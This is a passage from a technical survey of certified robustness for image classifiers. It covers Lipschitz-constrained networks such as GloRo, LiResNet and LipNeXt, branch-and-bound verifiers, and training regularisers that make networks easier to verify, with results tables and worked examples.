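When Melis and colleagues trained both distillation methods with the same teacher and software, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and CC-Dist certified 59.8%. CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy, 81.0% against 79.2%. The certified gap probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, because they ran both methods with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist had certified 64.4% in De Palma's experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap.

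### Certified losses and resistance to attacks

The same experiments show whether a certified loss also makes a network harder to attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for each teacher and its student.

| Student's method | Dataset and radius | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| CC-Dist | ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
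| AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.3 | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| AD-CERT | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.2% | 31.1% |

The student is more empirically robust than its teacher only on MNIST at radius 0.3. Elsewhere the certified loss lowers empirical robustness by 0.4 to 7.4 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the drop comes from the IBP term, not from imitation. When Melis and colleagues removed that term, the student reached 73.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 68.4% with it and 72.4% for the teacher.

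Interval bounds can still help when the attack used in training is weak, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues found with catastrophic overfitting.

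## How does limiting a network's sensitivity give a guarantee?

The relaxations in the previous sections compute new bounds for every input. Another kind of proof takes less computation. It bounds how fast the margin can change anywhere, then certifies each input with a single division.

The Lipschitz constant K of the margin m is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so for every input x and change δ,

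$$|m(x+\delta)-m(x)|\le K\,\|\delta\|.$$

After a change δ to the input, the margin is at least m(x) − K‖δ‖. This is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than m(x)/K, so the network's answer cannot change within that distance. If K is larger than the true constant, the proof is still valid but the certified radius is smaller. With several classes, the correct class has a separate margin over each of the others. Each margin gives a radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of these.

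The usual way to bound K is to multiply the layers' constants. If one layer stretches differences by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1.

The first layer of the two-input network turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which multiplies the length of every vector by √2. The last layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's and also has norm √2, so K = √2 × √2 = 2. At (1, 0.5) the margin is 1 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5, equal to the true radius. At (0.9, 1.0) the margin is 1.9 and the certified radius is 0.95, slightly below the true radius of 1.0. The first-order estimate at that point was 1.34, which is too large.

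### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

In d dimensions, an ℓ∞ change of size r can have a Euclidean length of up to r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore covers only an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5/√d. For the two-input network this is 0.354, while the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. The covered ℓ∞ radius shrinks further as images get larger. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 36/255, the most common setting in this line of work, covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.65/255.

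One can also multiply layer norms that measure ℓ∞ changes directly. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives the ℓ∞ norm of a linear layer as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers of the two-input network then have norm 2, so K = 4 and the certified radius is 0.25, the same as with IBP. Most Lipschitz methods, however, certify ℓ2 balls, so their results are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results for IBP and CROWN.

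### Why the product is usually loose

Multiplying the layers' norms overestimates the true Lipschitz constant when the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million.

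An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it preserves the length of every vector. A chain of orthogonal layers does too, so the product of their norms, 1, is the chain's exact Lipschitz constant. The first layer of the two-input network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why the network's certificate is so tight. ReLU loses some tightness by setting negative values to zero. Most Lipschitz networks replace it with MinMax, which sorts neurons in pairs and so preserves the length of gradients.

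Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured how loose the product bound was on a small convolutional network trained without any regulariser. The bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, while that slope was 1.13 times the typical slope near individual inputs. These are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest point, but they suggest most of the looseness comes from multiplying norms and little from using one constant for all inputs.

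Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had drawn a different conclusion. They argued that a good robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and that a global constant reflects only the transitions. Their certificate uses the steepest slope within a ball of radius R around the input:

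$$r=\max_{R>0}\,\min\Big\{R,\;\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_{+}}\Big\}.$$

Here c is the predicted class and ‖·‖₊ is the dual norm. The radius cannot exceed R, because the slope outside the ball is unknown. On networks with one hidden layer, the local certificates were up to eight times larger than global ones. Hein and Andriushchenko expected global constants to be useless for deep networks. But their global constant was a product of two layer norms, so the comparison also reflects the looseness that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

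### Penalties that lower the constant

A designer can control the constant with a soft penalty, which discourages large norms, or with a hard constraint, which makes them impossible. The cross-Lipschitz regulariser of Hein and Andriushchenko is a soft penalty. For n training inputs and C classes it is

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{nC^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l,m=1}^{C}\|\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_m(x_i)\|_2^2 .$$

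Adding the same function to every class score doesn't change the network's answers or this penalty, Ω, but it would change a Jacobian penalty. Like other gradient penalties, Ω measures slopes only at the training points, so the proof has to come from the local certificate afterwards. The regulariser increased the certified radii on MNIST but brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10. On a 32-layer network, the smallest adversarial changes that an attack could find were two to three times larger with the regulariser than with weight decay or dropout. Training took ten times as long, and no certificate was available for a network that deep.

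Parseval networks control the layers themselves. The penalty for a weight matrix W is (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when the columns of W are orthogonal and have length 1. Instead of minimising it fully, Cisse and colleagues take one small step after each ordinary update:

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W .$$

The Parseval update changes each singular value s of the weight matrix W, the factor by which W stretches one of its principal directions, to s + βs(1 − s²), which moves s towards 1. A Parseval network also takes a weighted average of two branches where an ordinary network would add them, because adding can double the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-100, a Parseval network was 55.4% accurate under a moderate FGSM attack, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary network. FGSM is a single-step attack, so this is weak evidence of robustness, and Cisse and colleagues did not report certified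 accuracy. They also considered keeping the matrices exactly orthogonal during training but judged that this would take too much computation.

Lipschitz-margin training builds the certificate into the loss. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, then changing the input by a length c can reduce the lead of one class over another by at most √2·cL. The factor √2 appears because the lead is a difference of two scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the cross-entropy. This gives a verified loss that uses a Lipschitz bound instead of interval bounds, and gradient descent can reduce it by raising the correct class's lead or by lowering L. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function.

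Power iteration estimates each spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and then by Wᵀ until it points in the direction that W stretches most. One iteration per training step is enough because the weights change slowly, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Each estimate is at most the true norm, so stopping too early gives a constant that is too small and a certificate that may be false. The final certificate therefore requires an error bound or a full singular value decomposition.

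### GloRo and the case for a global constant

GloRo, the method of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, adds an extra output, ⊥, that means "not certified". If j is the class with the highest score and Kᵢⱼ bounds the Lipschitz constant of fⱼ − fᵢ, then

$$f_\perp(x)=\max_{i\neq j}\big(f_i(x)+K_{ij}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The ⊥ score is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to class j, after a change of size ε. The network gives an answer only if fⱼ is higher. Suppose the two classes of the two-input network have scores m and 0. At (1, 0.5), these scores are 1 and 0. With a radius of ε = 0.3, the ⊥ score is 0.6, so the answer is certified. With a radius of 0.6, the ⊥ score is 1.2, so the network abstains.

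Because ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy on the extended outputs already trains for robustness. Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss modelled on TRADES,

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f^{\,\varepsilon}(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big),$$

where f̄^ε is the network with the extra output. Unlike the attack in TRADES, the ⊥ score can never underestimate the worst change.

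They also proved a theorem that answers the objection to global constants. If local Lipschitz constants can certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then some other function gives the same answers at those points and certifies them all with one global constant. Two certified points with different answers must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need two answers. One can therefore give every location the answer of its nearest certified point, draw the boundary where the answer changes, and define the new function as the signed distance to that boundary. Its slope never exceeds 1, and every certified point is more than ε from the boundary, so a global constant of 1 certifies them all.

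Leino and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, or that a product of layer norms would give a tight bound for it. Their experiments are better evidence that global constants can work. GloRo certified 63% of MNIST test images at ℓ2 radius 1.58, more than earlier deterministic methods. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, it reached 58.4% certified accuracy and 77.0% clean accuracy.

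### Layers that cannot stretch their input

Hard constraints use a formula to build each layer from free parameters so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is always at most 1. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main formulas. Two of them start from a skew-symmetric matrix V, meaning Vᵀ = −V.

- Cayley layers use W = (I + V)⁻¹(I − V), which is orthogonal.
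- SOC layers use the matrix exponential, W = exp(V) = I + V + V²/2 + V³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal.
- AOL layers start from any matrix V and divide its column i by the square root of Σⱼ|VᵀV|ᵢⱼ. The result cannot lengthen any vector, and training tends to make it nearly orthogonal.
- SLL layers compute x − 2V D⁻¹σ(Vᵀx), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU and D is a diagonal matrix with entries Σⱼ|VᵀV|ᵢⱼqⱼ/qᵢ for positive numbers qᵢ. This adds a correction to the input, as a residual network does.

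In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has one free number, t. The exponential turns the matrix into a rotation by the angle t, and the Cayley formula turns it into a rotation by 2 arctan t. For larger matrices, the exponential needs a long sum, while the Cayley formula needs a matrix inverse and, for convolutions, Fourier transforms as well.

Hu, Leino and colleagues compared the formulas on the same CIFAR-10 network by changing only its dense layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer. They used GloRo to control the convolutions in every case, and added their own formula, which uses the Cholesky decomposition, a fast matrix factorisation.

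| Control of the dense layers | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo penalty | 86.1% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Cayley | 86.3% | 77.2% | 52.1% |
| Matrix exponential | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.6% |
| AOL | 85.1% | 75.4% | 50.0% |
| SLL | 85.5% | 75.6% | 52.3% |
| Cholesky | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.5% |

At 36/255 the best and worst differ by only 2.7 points, and the soft penalty does better than two of the hard constraints. The Cholesky version took 32 seconds per epoch and the matrix exponential took 51. The comparison also exposed a fault in the public SLL code, which produced layers that broke the Lipschitz bound. Hu, Leino and colleagues used a corrected version for the comparison, but certificates from the faulty code may not be valid.

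### LiResNet and the lack of capacity

Residual networks add a layer's output to its input, x + g(x), which makes very deep networks easier to train. The simple bound for such a block is 1 plus the constant of g, which is loose when g partly cancels x. If g(x) = −0.5x, the block halves its input, but the bound is 1.5. For 12 such blocks in a row, the bound is about 130.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* by making g a plain convolution. The block is then a single linear map, I + W, so power iteration can estimate its norm directly. They called the network LiResNet and trained it with EMMA, a loss that penalises the worst case for several wrong classes at once. On ImageNet, it reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with 51 million parameters.

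Adding more blocks to LiResNet stopped improving it after about a dozen. According to the 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, it could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training images, which ordinary networks of that size memorise easily. They suspect that small errors in each block's bound multiply with depth, so the loss constrains a deep network more than necessary. Adding eight large dense layers at the end of the network raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%, and making those layers orthogonal raised it to 75.6%.

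Extra data had a larger effect. They trained an image generator on the CIFAR-10 training set and mixed three generated images with every real one. Certified accuracy was 69.2% with real images alone, 75.4% with generated images alone and 78.1% with the mixture. On CIFAR-100, the mixture raised certified accuracy from 39.0% to 50.1%. They attribute this to generated images being easier to classify, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers. They also filtered out bad images with a classifier trained partly on 940 million outside images, but this added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

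### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal manifold

If capacity is the obstacle, much larger networks should help, provided that their layers can be kept orthogonal without too much computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, return to the approach that seemed prohibitive in 2017 and update the orthogonal matrices directly. The set of all orthogonal matrices is a curved surface, or manifold, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. An update that stays on it works as follows for a matrix X with gradient G:

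1. Remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface, which leaves G − X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.
2. Multiply the result by Xᵀ, keep its skew-symmetric part, and scale it by the learning rate to get a small skew-symmetric matrix A.
3. Replace X with X·exp(A).

As in SOC layers, exp(A) is orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too. LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, a common optimiser that averages gradients over several steps.

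Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but A is small because large networks train with small learning rates. When the norm of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. It adds the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term for norms up to 1. Above 1, it computes the full exponential. Each update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

The shortened sum slightly lengthens vectors, by about one part in ten million for a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions. Ten thousand such steps would add 0.1%, and if this happened to one matrix in each of 32 layers, the true constant would be about 3% higher than the certificate assumes. LipNeXt therefore projects X onto the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch, by computing the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replacing X with UVᵀ. A second stabiliser periodically returns the weights to an earlier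 state and applies only half of the updates made since then. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, certified accuracy was 73.2% with both stabilisers, 72.3% without the projection and 72.4% without the second stabiliser.

### Shifts instead of convolutions

Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, and orthogonal convolutions are slow. LipNeXt instead moves some of the channels, the separate numbers stored for each pixel, by one pixel. One sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and the rest stay in place. Values that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. The operation only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly. A block computes

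$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^{\top}S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, p encodes the position of each pixel and b is a constant. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. There is no attention layer, since ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound.

Removing the shift lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

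Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts its input and may change its sign. Their proof assumes without justification that all non-zero entries are equal. The theorem is also false for kernels as wide as the image. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (−1, 1, 1, 1)/2 preserves every distance and has four non-zero entries.

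A convolution that treats each channel separately, with a kernel no wider than about half the image, can preserve distances only if the kernel has a single non-zero entry. The small kernels in common use are well within this width limit. To preserve distances, a kernel must have zero overlap with every shifted copy of itself, where overlap means the sum of the products of matching entries. In one dimension, if a kernel has several non-zero entries, a copy can be shifted so that its first non-zero entry lines up with the original's last. Only one product is then non-zero, so the overlap cannot be zero. SOC and Cayley convolutions are not covered by this result because they preserve distances by mixing channels.

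### What the larger networks achieve

The table gives results without generated data, as Hu and colleagues list them. BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, builds orthogonal convolutions with Fourier transforms.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
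| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
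| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt certifies more images than BRONet at every radius, by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The larger LipNeXt certifies fewer CIFAR-10 images than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Lipschitz networks have therefore become large enough to overfit, whereas LiResNet underfitted.

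Training on generated images again helps. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 81.7% of images at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. BRONet, with 68 million parameters and generated data, reaches 87.2%, 78.3% and 54.5% on the same three measures. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, the large LipNeXt certifies 28.3% of images, slightly less than the 29.0% for the extended LiResNet of 2024.

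Hu and colleagues trained separate networks on ImageNet for two radii. Radius 1 is more common in work on randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Extended LiResNet | 83M | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
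| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain of about 8 points at radius 1 is over a LiResNet with roughly one fortieth as many parameters, the only other network listed at that radius. This comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of size. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet with generated data, though its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher.

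LipNeXt makes it practical to train networks with a billion parameters. On eight H100 processors, an epoch takes 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt also trains reliably with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers.

Hu and colleagues also tested how certified accuracy changes with network size, using 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters along the way added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less. At width 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128.

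## How can training make a network easier to verify?

IBP bounds are quick to compute, but they prove little about a network that wasn't trained for them. Networks trained adversarially, or with losses such as MTL-IBP, usually need a complete verifier, which can take many minutes per image. It spends most of that time on unstable neurons. Several regularisers are therefore designed to reduce the number of unstable neurons, or how much each one loosens the bounds.

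### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. For one image and one perturbation ball, a typical run goes as follows:

1. Run an attack such as PGD. If it finds a wrong answer in the ball, stop, because the network is not robust there.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, stop, because the network is robust.
3. Pick an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive.
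4. Bound the margin again in each case. The neuron is now linear, so the bound is usually tighter.
5. Drop every case with a positive bound and repeat from step 3 on the others, until no case is left or one of them yields a counterexample.

Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear, so a linear programme can solve that case exactly. The method is therefore complete, given enough time.

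For the two-input network at (1, 0.5) and radius 0.3, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is 0.35, and only the second neuron is unstable. If that neuron is active, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4 in the ball. If it is inactive, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Every input in the ball falls under one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.4, which is the exact worst margin.

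The 0.9 is still loose, because it occurs at (0.7, 0.2), where the neuron is active. A verifier can tighten it by using the condition that defines the case, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0,

$$x_1+x_2\;\ge\;x_1+x_2+\beta(x_1-x_2).$$

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2x₁, which is at least 1.4, the true minimum for this case.

CROWN had already proved robustness at radius 0.3, so the split only tightened the bound. At radius 0.45 the split is necessary, because CROWN's bound is −0.10, while the bounds for the two cases are 0.10 and 0.60. With one split, a verifier can prove robustness at every radius below the true limit of 0.5, whereas CROWN alone can do so only up to about 0.417.

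Each split replaces one case with two, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a billion for thirty. Real searches are usually much smaller, because fixing one neuron can make others stable and many cases end early. These reductions are smallest when the neurons depend on separate parts of the input. Suppose a network sums the margins of 20 copies of the two-input network, each with its own inputs centred at (1, 0.5) with radius 0.45. An unsplit copy adds −0.10 to the bound, and a split copy with an active neuron adds 0.10. Along the branch where every split neuron is active, the bound becomes positive only after 11 splits, and each of those splits creates another branch to check.

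### Satisfiability solvers, integer programming and α,β-CROWN

Early complete verifiers were based on satisfiability solvers, which look for values that meet a list of constraints. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programmes. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent at first, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when repairs keep failing. Marabou, its 2019 successor, supports more kinds of layer and can divide the search among processors.

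NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for its state and uses conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in satisfiability solving. When bounds show that some combination of states contains no counterexample, the solver records a clause that excludes it. For example, if no counterexample can have neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, the solver can skip that pair in every other branch.

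Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which optimises over ordinary variables and whole-number variables together. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, output y and a binary variable a, the constraints are

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le ua,\quad y\le z-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints instead describe the triangle under CROWN's upper line. The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on the binary variables. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so they add little to the search.

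α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds on a graphics processor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier improves by gradient ascent, and the β for multipliers like the one in the example above. The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation without excluding any real counterexample. For smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

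### Penalising the bounds of unstable neurons

In 2019 Xiao and colleagues proposed the ReLU stability loss, which acts on the lower and upper bounds lᵢ and uᵢ of each neuron's input:

$$R_{\text{RS}}=-\sum_i\tanh(1+l_iu_i).$$

The product lᵢuᵢ is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. A neuron adds nearly −1 to the penalty when both bounds are well above or well below zero, and nearly +1 when its interval extends far on both sides of zero. In the two-input network at radius 0.3, the second neuron has the interval [−0.1, 1.1], so it adds −tanh(0.89) ≈ −0.71. Gradient descent can lower the penalty by moving the whole interval above or below zero.

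The tanh limits the influence of any single neuron, but it also weakens the training signal where intervals are wide. When the product of a neuron's lower and upper bounds is −5, the slope of the penalty is only about 0.001, so if bounds are very loose, the penalty could do almost nothing to make most neurons stable.

IBP-R, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues proposed in 2022, penalises the gap between the exact verification problem and its relaxation. It computes this gap from interval bounds and trains on attacks from a larger ball than the one it has to certify. For an unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation has area |l|u/2, which is 0.055 for the second neuron of the two-input network. The area shrinks to zero as either bound approaches zero.

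IBP-R does not try to make interval bounds accurate throughout the network, so verification relies more on branch and bound. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, networks trained with IBP-R had more certified images than those trained with IBP at 2/255 but fewer at 8/255, where verification is harder.

### Keeping neurons in the same state

Neuron behaviour consistency avoids interval bounds during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, compare the neurons at x with those at a perturbed input x′. Ideally the regulariser would count how many neurons stay in the same state, but a count has no useful gradient. They replace it with

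$$s(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\cos\big(v_i(x),v_i(x')\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where vᵢ(x) lists the values entering the ReLUs of hidden layer i. The cosine is 1 when two such lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. The weight γᵢ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest and so on, so the smaller layers count most. The full loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)-\beta\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}s(x,x').$$

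A few steps of gradient search approximate the minimum. In the two-input network, the values entering the ReLUs are (1.5, 0.5) at the centre and (1.5, −0.1) at (0.7, 0.8), where the second neuron is inactive. The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.93, the lowest in the ball. At (1, 0.2), where the margin is smallest but neither neuron changes state, the similarity to the centre is 0.96. Searching for inconsistent neurons can therefore lead to a different input from searching for a low margin.

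Without the hidden-layer cosine terms, this loss would be the same as TRADES, so comparing the two gives a fair indication of what those terms add, although the two methods may need different values of β. The table gives results for a small convolutional network that Liu and colleagues trained and verified on MNIST at radius 0.3. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

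| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Stable neurons | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.0% | 93.1% | 6.2% | 29.4% | 81.1 s |
| Adversarial training | 98.2% | 83.3% | 40.7% | 35.5% | 64.3 s |
| ReLU stability | 98.9% | 89.3% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 94.3 s |
| Neuron consistency | 98.8% | 91.3% | 47.8% | 60.1% | 47.8 s |

Compared with TRADES, neuron consistency doubles the share of images proved robust but lowers accuracy under PGD attack by 1.8 points. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from easier verification, with no sign of greater robustness.

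The ReLU stability penalty is designed to create stable neurons, but surprisingly, it left fewer of them than TRADES, which has no such penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's dependence on bounds, which shift when the radius changes. But this network was verified at its training radius, so a weak penalty or nearly flat tanh terms are more likely explanations. The figures are poor evidence of what a well-tuned version could do.

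The two regularisers work well together. Adding neuron consistency to ReLU stability training raised the share of stable neurons by 69.1 points and the share of images proved robust by 72.4 points. It also cut the average verification time by 86 seconds. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points and accuracy under PGD attack fell by 3.0 points.

On a larger MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters, consistency training let the verifier prove more images robust at radius 0.2 but not at radius 0.3. At radius 0.2, the verifier proved 46.3% of images robust after consistency training and at most 2.3% after any of the other three methods. At radius 0.3, it proved none after any method. Although 52.5% of neurons were stable after consistency training, the rest were too many for the verifier to handle within the time limit. CROWN-IBP, a certified training method, did much better at this radius, with 93.0%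 certified accuracy on MNIST, though on a different network.

### Sparsity, pruning and smaller output sets

Sparse networks have many weights equal to zero. A common regulariser for making a network sparse is λΣ|w|, the sum of the absolute weights scaled by λ, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. Interval widths depend on absolute weights, so removing a weight narrows the intervals in the next layer and may make some neurons stable.

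Other methods change the network during or after training. Pruning removes inactive neurons, or unstable neurons that contribute little to the answers. Bias shaping adjusts the constant that an unstable neuron adds, so that the neuron's interval no longer contains zero. Linearity grafting replaces the ReLU of an unstable neuron with a linear function. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) use mixed-integer programming to search for a sparser version of a finished network. Liu and colleagues consider this approach too computationally demanding for large networks.

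Set-based training, by Koller, Ladner and Althoff, encloses the input ball in a zonotope, passes the zonotope through the network, and combines the ordinary loss with a term that grows with the size of the resulting output enclosure. For the two-input network at radius 0.3, the true range of the margin is [0.4, 1.6]. Intervals give [−0.2, 2.1], while a zonotope gives about [0.35, 1.64]. Shrinking the enclosure reduces the looseness that later layers can add, so a fast verifier is more likely to succeed.

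The size of the output set is an indirect measure of robustness, because increases in the margin, which are harmless, enlarge the set as much as decreases do. Dividing all the scores by 10 would also shrink the set to a tenth of its size without changing any answers. The ordinary loss has to prevent this by rewarding large margins.

### When easier checking means more robustness

Stabilising a neuron can raise the worst margin, lower it or leave it unchanged. The table shows several changes to the second neuron of the two-input network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), at the input (1, 0.5) with radius 0.3.

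| Change | Method with this kind of effect | State in the ball | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | unstable | 0.40 |
| Weight on x₁ lowered to 0.8 | IBP | unstable | 0.54 |
| Weight on x₁ raised to 1.15 | ReLU stability | active | 0.21 |
| Constant of 0.1 added | Bias shaping | active | 0.30 |
| ReLU replaced by its input | Linearity grafting | linear | 0.40 |
| Neuron removed | Pruning | – | 0.90 |

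If training can adjust only the weight on x₁, the ReLU stability loss raises it, because this moves the neuron's lower bound above zero. A verifier then needs no split, but the worst margin is half as large. IBP's verified loss lowers the weight instead, which makes the network more robust but leaves the neuron unstable. Removing the neuron gives the largest margin here, but the margin is then ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is never negative, so the network never predicts the other class.

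Stability penalties therefore need to be combined with a loss that rewards robustness, such as an adversarial or verified loss. A verified loss also rewards tighter bounds, but it cannot fall below the true worst-case loss. Once the bounds are exact, only a larger worst-case margin can reduce it.

The reverse operation is also possible. ReLUSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. One way to do this uses the identity

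$$z=1.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5-z).$$

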